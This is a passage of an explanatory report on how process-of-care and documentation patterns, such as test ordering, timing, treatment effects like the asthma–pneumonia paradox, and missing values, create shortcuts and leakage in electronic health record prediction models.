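# Process-of-care and documentation shortcuts in electronic health record prediction models

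## What do health records record besides the patient's condition?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's visits, orders, test results, treatments, notes and diagnosis codes. Hospitals and researchers use large collections of these records to build clinical prediction models, which use a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a later outcome, such as death in hospital, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or readmission within 30 days. They hope the models will detect risks that a busy clinician would miss.

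Clinicians produce health records while caring for patients, so the data also reflect what the clinicians suspected, what they did about it and what they wrote down later. A model can score well by learning from this information instead of from signs of the illness. A feature that lets it do this is called a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that does not hold, or does not help, once people use the model.

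### From the patient to the record

A man with chest pain appears in a hospital's data only if he goes to the hospital. A doctor there suspects a heart attack and orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The doctor starts aspirin and a blood thinner, perhaps before the result arrives, and writes a note. After the man goes home, a trained coder reads the signed notes and assigns ICD codes, the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals use largely for billing. If he had stayed at home, or if the doctor had suspected indigestion, the same heart attack would have left different data or none.

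In *Electronic Health Records–Based Phenotyping*, a chapter of an online textbook on clinical trials, Richesson, Wiley and colleagues point out that records exist only for people who have a reason to see a clinician, often an illness, and are able to see one. They write that what gets recorded also depends on the clinician's experience, the available equipment, insurance coverage and the organisation's coding practices, but that how much each of these matters is largely unknown. Money has long influenced what gets recorded. According to *Using Electronic Health Records for the Learning Health System*, the first electronic health records supported clinical care, and billing became their main focus only after diagnosis-related groups were created to estimate what a hospital stay costs.

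Entries in a health record can reflect clinicians' decisions and payment rules as well as the patient's condition. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) note that the date on a diabetes code is the day a physician made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. The billing code for a visit may reflect reimbursement rules more than the patient's complaint. A raised white blood cell count appears in the record only if someone orders the test. They also cite research in which new depression-related diagnoses rose sharply once practices were paid to screen for depression, an increase that could occur even if depression had not become more common.

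This view is usually called the healthcare process model, a name given by the informatics researchers Hripcsak and Albers. As Agniel and colleagues summarise the model, the record is an indirect measure of the patient's true state because the recording process stands between the two. Richesson and colleagues reproduce a diagram from Hripcsak and Albers's 2013 paper to show that a clinician has to perceive, interpret and record the patient's state before it becomes data, and that information can be lost or changed at each step.

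Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, used a New York hospital's records from 1996 to 1999 to repeat a well-known 1997 study that had sorted pneumonia patients into five classes of severity. An automatic search found 18,715 cases. Class I, which should have been the healthiest, had almost twice the mortality of Class II. When the researchers read the charts, they found many patients who did not have pneumonia, and many in Class I who belonged in Class III or higher. Some had arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department. The staff had spent little time writing down their symptoms, so except for the death, their records looked like those of healthy patients.

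Requiring a pneumonia code, and a discharge summary for inpatients, brought the mortality figures into line with the 1997 study. It also cut the sample to 1,935 cases and may have excluded some of the sickest people. The researchers knew something was wrong only because they could compare their data with the older, hand-checked study, and most people who build prediction models have no such study to compare with.

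### Orders and results

Some data in a health record reflect the patient's condition more directly than others. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) defines clinician-initiated data as data that exist because of a clinician's particular action, inaction or insight. Examples are non-routine test orders, prescriptions, diagnoses, referrals and procedure orders. The definition excludes routine orders and direct physiological measurements because they involve no judgement about the individual patient.

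A single blood test can produce both clinician-initiated data and data about the patient's condition. When a doctor orders a troponin test for a patient with chest pain, the order is clinician-initiated and reflects the doctor's suspicion. The troponin level reflects the state of the patient's heart, whatever the doctor thought. If a hospital ran the test on everyone at admission, the order would not reflect suspicion. Classifying the columns of a database therefore requires knowing the hospital's routine as well as the column names.

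A model that relies on whether a test was ordered can also make predictions that contradict the test's result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who orders a test out of concern about a condition with a poor prognosis. The result is normal and the clinician rules the condition out, but the model may still rate the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered. The clinician may then start looking for a danger because of a high score that reflects only their own earlier concern.

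Their sample of one heart-attack patient's first-day charges lists an electrocardiogram, a heart ultrasound, two troponin tests, aspirin and the blood thinner heparin. It also lists two blood cultures, an antibiotic and two inhaled drugs for the airways. The charges include no test results, but a reader can guess from them that the staff were treating a heart attack and had not ruled out a chest infection.

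Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, put the problem in symbols. Let O be a measurement, and let S equal 1 if somebody decides to take it and 0 if nobody does. Suspicion prompts many measurements, so the values that enter the record differ from the values that the unmeasured patients would have had:

P(O | S = 1) ≠ P(O | S = 0)

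The decision S can depend on the disease, but also on the hospital, earlier results, whether an ambulance brought the patient in, and which team took the case. Researchers use the term "informative presence" when the existence or timing of a measurement predicts the outcome apart from its value, as with a blood count taken at 4 a.m. A training algorithm cannot distinguish patterns that come from disease from those that come from the process of care, so it uses any that predict the outcome.

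### How researchers train and score a model

Much of the research uses MIMIC, a public database of de-identified records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The current version contains measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). According to PhysioNet, which distributes the database, it covers over 65,000 intensive-care patients and over 200,000 emergency patients. Thousands of studies have used it, according to *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It is useful because hospitals seldom share such data, but it reflects one hospital's practices and gives only the final diagnosis codes for each stay, without showing when they were entered.

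To train a model, researchers pick a label, which is the recorded outcome to predict, and a set of features, which are inputs such as age, blood pressure and drugs given. The algorithm adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit the labels of past patients. The researchers then score the model on a test set of patients they held back from training.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 admissions, of which 20 end in death. That is the 2 percent that Ramadan and colleagues found in MIMIC-IV. The model flags 100 patients as high-risk, and 15 of the 20 who die are among them. The usual measures work out as follows:

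- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 15 of 20, or 75 percent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: 15 of 100, or 15 percent.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. There are 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. If the patient who died has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5.
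- Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model gave its 100 flagged patients an average risk of 30 percent and 15 of them died, it overstated their risk by a factor of two.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability makes a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated but does not change its AUROC. Positive predictive value depends on how common the outcome is. On a ward with 5 deaths per 1,000 admissions, a model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have a positive predictive value of about 4 percent.

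AUROC is the figure that papers tend to put first, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used it to ask how far a model can get on clinicians' actions alone. They took 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, and trained a neural network on demographic and admission details plus the charges from the first calendar day. The network saw no test results, vital signs or notes. They compared it with a published model that used full records:

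| Outcome | AUROC, charges only | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough because the full-record model came from two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, while the charges model had only half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. The charges also include many routine orders, and no one could tell which ones reflected a doctor's judgement. The result doesn't prove that full-record models get their accuracy from the same information, but it does provide a baseline. A model that reaches 0.89 for hospital deaths using every laboratory value and vital sign has not yet been shown to use more information than the hospital's bill contains.

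### Three problems behind a good score

People often call anything suspicious about a model's inputs "leakage", but the term then covers at least three problems that need different remedies.

Most obviously, a finished health record contains information that did not exist when the model was supposed to make its prediction. Ramadan and colleagues imagine a patient who comes in with unspecified abdominal pain, is diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and some days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day the only diagnosis available is abdominal pain, but a researcher who downloads the finished record gets all the codes at once, including cardiac arrest. A model that predicts death from those codes is using events that had not happened on the first day. Careless sampling can have the same effect. Lasko and colleagues describe datasets that follow sepsis patients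 from admission to the onset of sepsis but follow everyone else until discharge. Coming off a ventilator typically happens near discharge, so in these datasets it marks a patient as one who never had sepsis.

Other information is available in time but only repeats what clinicians already suspect. A model may learn that a troponin order raises the probability of a heart attack. Its prediction is often right, but the doctor who placed the order learns nothing from it. Similarly, fever and a racing heart may appear before the formal sepsis label, but at a point when, as Lasko and colleagues note, the sepsis is already clinically obvious. In this report, label leakage means information about the outcome that would be unavailable, or would add nothing new, when the model is used, so it includes these cases as well as information from the future. *A framework for understanding label leakage in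 machine learning for health care* (2023) likewise warns that avoiding leakage takes more nuance than the common advice of a "no time machine rule".

The remaining problem, called the treatment paradox, involves no leak. Suppose a hospital immediately gives an effective treatment to every patient with a certain warning sign, which reduces deaths among them from 20 in 100 to 4 in 100. Among patients without the sign, 8 in 100 die. A model trained on these records will find, correctly for these records, that the sign goes with a lower risk of death. If the hospital then uses the model's score to choose who can go without the treatment, deaths among patients with the sign will rise back to 20 in 100. The standard example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues state the general principle that a prognosis assumes the patient will receive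 a particular standard of care.

These three problems are easy to confuse because one entry can cause all of them. If a doctor orders a troponin test at 9:40, the order is information from the future for a model that must make its prediction at 9:00. A model that predicts at 10:00 can use the order, but doing so repeats the doctor's own suspicion. And if the order leads to prompt treatment that works, patients with the order may die less often than their condition alone would suggest.

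A high score on a test set does not rule out any of this. Holding patients back guards against overfitting, in which a model memorises patterns that arose by chance, but not against a pattern that runs through every patient's record, because the test patients' records came from the same hospital and the same extraction. The models that Ramadan and colleagues built from diagnosis codes alone reached AUROCs above 0.97 on held-out patients. Testing on a later year does not rule out the problem either. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised a model of new hypertension that had scored very highly on data from a later year.

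These faults affect accuracy differently in live use. A model that relied on future codes loses them on the first day, and its accuracy visibly drops. A model that repeats clinicians' suspicions may stay accurate as long as they keep ordering tests as before, so even a live trial can look successful unless someone checks what the staff already knew. The treatment paradox is the hardest to detect by measuring accuracy, because the predictions are correct for patients who get the usual care and become wrong only when someone relies on them to withhold that care.

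## Why did a model learn that asthma protects pneumonia patients?

The best-known case of the treatment paradox comes from a mid-1990s project by researchers in Pittsburgh. Doctors have to decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia or send them home with antibiotics. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home. The researchers therefore wanted a model to identify patients who would be safe at home. One of their models reportedly learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and a hospital that acted on it might have sent home people who needed urgent care.

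### Picking out patients to treat at home

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the project's main comparison. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each patient had 46 features, such as age, existing diseases, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings, and the label was death in hospital. The team trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, using eight methods that included logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability), a neural network, and a program that learned if-then rules.

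To compare the models, the team used each one to select a given fraction of patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those patients died. When a model selected about 30 percent of patients, fewer than 1.5 percent of those selected died, and this was true of every model. Across the range of fractions tested, the eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that a study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to detect a difference between logistic regression and the other methods.

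In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), the rule learner produced rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program then chose a subset of the rules, using a penalty for each kind of mistake. With equal penalties, the chosen rules were right for 90 percent of patients, but only because they called almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. When the penalty for a wrong "low risk" was 30 times the penalty for a wrong "high risk", the low-risk group shrank to 1,521 patients. Of these, 15 died, or about 1 percent, which was the death rate the project's clinicians were aiming for.

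Ambrosino and colleagues write that an emergency doctor deciding whether to admit a patient would typically have all the features their study used. But according to Cooper and colleagues, the database kept the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some values may have been recorded after the decision.

Both papers list asthma among the features, but neither prints a rule about it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), published two decades later, reports that on one of the pneumonia datasets the rule learner produced "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)". Rich Caruana had worked on the project as a graduate student. The 2015 paper explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and that this care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population.

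The project chose logistic regression even though neural networks were more accurate. On one dataset the networks had an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, though on the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02. The team knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as deleting the asthma column or retraining without asthma patients. But they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might learn that pregnancy is protective and recommend sending them home. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a researcher could look up the weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive.

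The project's own publications only partly support this account. Cooper and colleagues called the neural network a black box that was hard to inspect or correct, but they distinguished the models mainly by how many variables each one needed, because a model with few variables could fit on a paper form. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, found that a neural network was the best of 11 models on newer data from 2,287 patients, and estimated what hospitals would gain by using it. Fear of hidden patterns may well have led the team to decide against the neural network in the 1990s, but the evidence for that is Caruana's later recollection.

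### The asthma term in an additive model

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86 percent) had died, and used the same split between training and test patients. They wanted a model that was as accurate as a black box but that a doctor could still read. Their choice was a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

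Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that adds or subtracts risk according to one feature, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

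The training algorithm fits the single-feature curves first. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each one explains. The researchers kept ten pairs, which gave the model 56 terms. The test set AUROCs were:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 |

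These differences are small, but they show that the team lost no accuracy by using a model that people could read. Because the model adds its terms together, a reader can plot each one and see what it contributes. The plot for asthma has only two values, and the value for patients with asthma is below zero, meaning lower risk. An expert can repair the model by deleting that term or redrawing it above zero. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the model's predictions overall.

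In an invented example, a patient's other terms add up to log odds of −2.197, which is a 10 percent risk of death. An asthma term of −0.5 lowers the risk to 6.3 percent. Deleting the term returns it to 10 percent, and changing the term to +0.5 raises it to 15.5 percent. The expert has to decide which is right for a patient who goes home, because it cannot be determined from the data.

The model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and said they would edit or remove both terms if further investigation confirmed this. The explanation fits chest pain less clearly. Cooper and colleagues list the variable as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause, so it may have little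 to do with a history of heart trouble. The plots also showed oddities in the data, such as unmeasured values coded as zero.

In his later slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises keeping a suspicious feature in the model during training and editing its term afterwards. If someone removes the asthma column before training, related features such as wheezing can absorb part of the pattern, leaving no asthma term to correct. Editing has a milder form of the same weakness, because the chronic lung disease term may still lower the score of a patient whose asthma term has been fixed. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves change when researchers add or remove features, and that being able to read a model does not make it causal.

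### Risk averaged over past treatment

Let x be what the model knows about a patient, Y the patient's death, and a the treatment the patient received. A model trained on past records estimates

P(Y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) P(Y | x, a)

This is the average risk across the possible treatments, weighted by how often similar patients received each one. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient instead needs to know the risk if that patient goes home. Even a database that included outpatients would not provide that risk directly, because doctors tend to send home patients who look healthier in ways that x may not capture.

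The Pittsburgh database contained no outpatients, so Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. They thought the ideal solution would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but rejected it as unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home. If the intensive-care explanation is true, the assumption fails for asthma patients.

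An invented case shows how. Suppose that 20 percent of asthma patients with pneumonia die without intensive care and 5 percent die with it, that all of them receive it, and that 11 percent of other patients die. The model then learns

P(death | asthma) = (1 × 0.05) + (0 × 0.20) = 0.05

The 20 percent figure has a weight of zero, so no amount of data from the same hospitals would reveal it. Caruana gives a similar example in a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives daily aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease, nobody can use its records to estimate those patients' risk without aspirin.

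Now suppose that the hospital lets the model decide admissions and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6 percent, including all the asthma patients. Out of every 100 of them, 20 die instead of 5. Testing the model would not reveal this problem, because the asthma patients in the test set also received intensive care. A model that predicted a 20 percent risk for them would score worse than one that predicted 5 percent.

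The model can make this mistake even if some asthma patients don't receive intensive care. If a share q of them receive it, and hospitals choose them without regard to how ill they are, the death rate recorded for asthma patients is 0.20 − 0.15q. Asthma would look protective when q is greater than 0.6, because that rate would then be below the other patients' 11 percent.

In the 2017 slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana calls the same model good for health insurers but in need of repair before a hospital uses it for admissions. An insurer could use it to forecast deaths among its members because the insurer does not choose their treatment. If hospitals keep sending asthma patients to intensive care, 5 percent of them will die, and an insurer that changed the figure to 20 percent would forecast four times as many deaths as occurred. The 5 percent figure holds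 only while hospitals keep treating these patients the same way.

### Was intensive care really the reason?

Caruana and colleagues present the intensive-care explanation as fact but do not test it. They could not have tested it with the 46 features, because none of them records intensive care. The explanation has also changed over the years. Caruana's 2017 slides add that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and the introduction to the 2024 interview mentions early care and high-quality care but not intensive care.

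Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in Swiss patients. For *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, they used records of every hospital stay in Switzerland from 2002 to 2010 and matched 2,700 pneumonia patients who had asthma with patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease. In hospital, 1.4 percent of the asthma patients died, against 4.8 percent of the others. Because the patients were matched by age, age cannot be the whole explanation, and the GA2M also had a separate term for age. The gap was much smaller for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease common in smokers, at 5.8 against 6.7 percent. The Swiss database lacked information on intensive care and medication, so the researchers could not tell whether treatment was responsible.

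British data from the 2009 influenza pandemic make the intensive-care explanation harder to accept. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013) studied 1,520 patients in 75 hospitals. Among patients with asthma, 11.2 percent went to intensive care or died, compared with 19.8 percent of the rest. So at most about one in nine of the asthma patients went to intensive care, yet they did better. American hospitals in the 1980s may have treated pneumonia quite differently, so this does not refute Caruana's account, but it shows that the pattern can arise without routine intensive care.

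*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* points to the same conclusion. It reports that among patients with severe sepsis, 21.6 percent of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4 percent of those without asthma. All of the patients were already in intensive care, so admission to it cannot explain the gap. The rates are unadjusted, though, and only 125 patients had stable asthma.

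There is some direct evidence that people with asthma get treatment earlier. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients, including 139 with asthma. Of those with asthma, 32 percent had previously taken antibiotics, compared with 24 percent of the others, and their pneumonia was less severe on arrival. They were also about nine years younger on average. But their death rate was similar to that of the other patients, so the study did not find the survival advantage that early care is supposed to explain, though with so few asthma patients it could easily have missed one.

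The evidence for COPD is also mixed. *Severity and outcomes of hospitalised community acquired pneumonia* found that 37.1 percent of patients with COPD had received antibiotics before reaching hospital, compared with 28.3 percent of other patients. But the patients with COPD arrived with worse respiratory failure, so early treatment had not made them less ill by then.

Dusemund and colleagues tested the early-care explanation by looking at people with heart failure, whom doctors also watch closely. Those patients died more often than their matched controls (12.5 versus 9.4 percent), so they concluded that early care probably did not explain the asthma result. This is a weak test, because heart failure can kill people however quickly they see a doctor.

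Doctors might also admit people with asthma more readily, which would fill the hospital records with milder cases. Myles and colleagues rejected this explanation, according to *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection*, because patients with asthma had pneumonia on admission as often as the others and were more likely to have severe breathing problems. The British team concluded instead that steroids taken before admission partly explained the better outcomes. Dusemund and colleagues also suggest steroid inhalers as a possible cause, but Terraneo and colleagues found that regular inhaler use made no difference to how their asthma patients first presented.

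Misdiagnosis could produce the pattern even if treatment had no effect, but none of these studies measured it. An asthma attack causes coughing and breathlessness, so a doctor could record it as pneumonia. The data would then include a patient with little chance of dying from pneumonia. The Pittsburgh team selected patients by diagnosis code and did not require a positive chest X-ray, though it was one of the features. Hripcsak and colleagues read the charts of patients selected by a similar automatic search in New York and found that many did not have pneumonia, but they did not look at asthma in particular.

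The pattern in the data is well supported, but its cause is still uncertain, and the right repair depends on the cause. If intensive care kept asthma patients alive, an expert should raise the asthma term before a hospital uses the model for admissions. If these patients came in earlier with milder infections, or some of them never had pneumonia, they might also be at low risk at home, and raising the term would fill beds with people who did not need them. A hospital that doesn't know the cause should still raise the term, because an unnecessary admission usually does less harm than sending home someone who needed intensive care.

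## What does the ordering and timing of a test reveal, apart from its result?

If Caruana's account is right, the asthma pattern arose because treatment changed who died. A blood test seldom changes the outcome by itself, but an order for one can still reflect a doctor's concern, especially if it comes at an unusual hour or within a day of the last test. Agniel and colleagues compared how well the timing of tests and their results predict death.

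### Three-year survival and 272 laboratory tests

The study covered 272 kinds of laboratory test and 669,452 patients who visited either of two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. The label was whether the record showed the patient as alive in July 2009. For each patient and each kind of test, the researchers picked one test at random from that year and looked up the previous test of the same kind.

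In a study of 272 tests, whether a patient had a test predicted survival for 233 of them, even in a model that already included the patient's age, sex and race. For 211 of those, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were less likely to die.

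The white blood cell count shows how timing comes in. Of the 227,505 patients who had one, 92.9 percent survived, against 95.0 percent of the whole group. Part of the gap is age, but after adjustment for age, sex and race the odds of death were still 1.45 times as high for patients with a count. The result mattered too: 94.3 percent of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7 percent of those with a low count and 87.9 percent of those with a high one. But an unusual time could cancel out a normal result, or worse:

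| Normal count taken | Survival | Abnormal count taken | Survival, low count | Survival, high count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 a.m. | 85.4% | At 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Agniel and colleagues then compared how well two sets of variables predicted survival across all the tests. The first set was the results and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low, and the second was the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. They could fit models with two consecutive tests for 210 of the 272 kinds of test. For 36 of these, neither set improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the remaining 174 (68 percent), while the results did better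 for the other 56, including troponin, lactate and haemoglobin.

The 68 percent figure depends heavily on the gap between tests, which was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 kinds of test. When the study used only one test per patient, leaving no gap to measure, the two sets of variables performed about equally well. The value or its flag was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or day for 118. The study also counted how often one set of variables predicted better than the other, and did not set out to measure how accurate either was.

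Agniel and colleagues issued a correction in October 2018 that changed only the range printed on the vertical axis of the graph of survival by hour and left the percentages unchanged.

### What a 4 a.m. test stands for

Agniel and colleagues attribute the 4 a.m. result to doctors generally seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night. Early-morning tests are also much more likely to come from inpatients than afternoon tests are. Taking the setting into account explained some of the association between hour and survival but not all of it. The researchers show this in a graph but don't quantify how much it explained.

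The early-morning figure may reflect hospital routine more than doctors' concern. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, note that hospitals typically take blood for laboratory tests in the early morning. A white cell count taken at 4 a.m. may therefore show only that the patient was in hospital for the routine blood draw. Being in hospital still predicts death, because inpatients are sicker than people who visit a clinic, but the timing would then reflect little clinical insight, and any model running on a ward would already have the information. Biology may also contribute. Kervezee and colleagues note that the number of circulating white cells varies over 24 hours, and Agniel and colleagues accept that some tests have real daily rhythms that their study could not separate from hospital routine.

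They also say they made their models too simple on purpose. The models left out the patient's diseases, drugs and smoking, and pooled two hospitals that may have worked differently, so the hour of a test could stand in for much of what was missing. The study is good evidence that timing carries information about a patient's prognosis, but much weaker evidence about how much timing would add to a model that already had a full record.

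### Sicker patients have fuller records

The quantity of data in a record also depends on how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics at a New York medical centre and its affiliated hospitals. To avoid judging health by the number of entries in the record, it used the class that an anaesthetist assigns to each patient, from 1 (healthy) to 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens life). In the year before the anaesthetic, class 4 patients had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as class 1 patients and medication orders on 6.85 times as many, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission. Anaesthetists consult the record when they choose a class, so they may have put some patients in a higher class because their records were long, but this probably doesn't account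 for a fivefold difference.

Researchers often drop patients who have too little data. In this sample, requiring one laboratory result in the past year would have excluded 25.2 percent of patients, and requiring one medication order would have excluded 54.3 percent. The remaining patients would be sicker than the hospital's patients in general, so a model trained on them may overestimate the risk of a healthier patient with little recorded data.

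### Why values are missing

The alternative is to keep these patients and handle their missing values. Whether that works depends on why the values are missing, and statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. As before, let O be the value a test would give and let S equal 1 if someone runs the test. Let X be everything else in the record.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(S = 1 | O, X) = P(S = 1). A laboratory drops a tray of tubes. The lost results are like the others, so a researcher can ignore them.
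- **Missing at random:** P(S = 1 | O, X) = P(S = 1 | X). A hospital tests most patients over 65 and few younger ones, and the record gives everyone's age. A researcher can estimate a missing result from tested patients of the same age.
- **Missing not at random:** P(S = 1 | O, X) still depends on O. A doctor notices that a patient looks pale, writes nothing down and orders a haemoglobin test. Untested patients with the same record were probably less pale, so their haemoglobin was probably higher.

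Clinical data usually belong in the third class, because doctors see and hear more than they record. Nobody can confirm this from the record alone, because distinguishing the second class from the third requires the missing values. The gaps can be large. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) used records of 707 patients to build an index of the body's wear and tear. All of them had a blood pressure reading, but more than 99 percent had no result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that is not part of routine screening.

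*ECG-LabWAS* (2026) shows what can go wrong when researchers treat tested patients as typical. Its model uses an electrocardiogram to estimate whether a patient's blood tests would be abnormal. The researchers set the cut-off for C-reactive protein to match the share of raised results among patients whose doctors had ordered the test. The model then classified about 60 percent of all admissions in MIMIC-IV as having raised C-reactive protein. The researchers had marked tests that were not done as unmeasured rather than normal, but they acknowledge that this did not remove the selection in which patients were tested.

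Informative presence means that whether a value is missing predicts the outcome. This is separate from whether a researcher can estimate the missing value, which is what Rubin's classes concern. For example, a doctor might order a test because a patient seems frail, even though frailty doesn't affect the result. A researcher could then easily estimate the untested patients' values, and the test order would still predict death.

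### Zeros in the pneumonia data

Whether a value was recorded can enter a model without anyone deciding to include it. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, 91 percent of patients had a heart rate of 0. Their additive model gave an odd curve for heart rate, with high risk at 10 to 30 beats a minute and at 125 to 200, and little variation in between. They found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the database had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered 0, the same code used for unmeasured rates.

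Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, was coded the same way, and most patients also had a 0 for it. The model gave these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues took this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. So the column also reflected doctors' impressions of who looked well, which a developer who checked only the column names would have missed.

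The heart rates are a less clear example of ordering. Hospital staff measure the pulse of nearly everyone with pneumonia, so most of those zeros probably stood for normal readings. The zeros cause a different problem, because a live system would send the model real heart rates such as 80, and no patient in the training data had such a value recorded. Caruana and colleagues say it is unclear what risk a model should predict in that range.

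### Giving the model the gaps on purpose

Developers can also give the model the pattern of measurement directly. The simplest way is to add a missingness indicator, a column that holds 1 if a value is missing and 0 if it is present. They can also add the number of times a test was done and the time since it was last done.

Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, tried indicators on 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The inputs were 13 measurements, such as heart rate, blood glucose and urine output, arranged by the hour. The task was to say which of 128 diagnoses each child had. They compared logistic regression with a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one step at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. These are the AUROCs averaged over the diagnoses:

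| Inputs | Logistic regression | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Values, with gaps filled by 0 | 0.724 | 0.813 |
| Values and indicators | 0.727 | 0.825 |
| Indicators only | 0.692 | 0.783 |

The models in the bottom row received only indicators of which measurements existed at each hour, not their values. For some diseases they did about as well as models given the values. The network identified diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, with an AUROC of 0.991 from indicators alone and 1.000 from values. For children on dialysis with end-stage kidney disease, indicators did better, at 0.904 against 0.855. These comparisons are based on perhaps 13 and 25 test cases, respectively. The inputs also covered the whole stay, and physicians assigned the diagnoses during or after it, so the models could be detecting how staff monitor a disease they have already found.

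Logistic regression gained little from the missing-value indicators because it can only use them to add a fixed amount to the score. If a value has weight w and its indicator has weight θ, a missing value adds θ, the same as filling the gap with θ/w. A recurrent network can use context to interpret a missing value. For example, Lipton and colleagues imagine one patient whose heart rate is missing because he went for a walk and another whose heart rate is missing because of an emergency.

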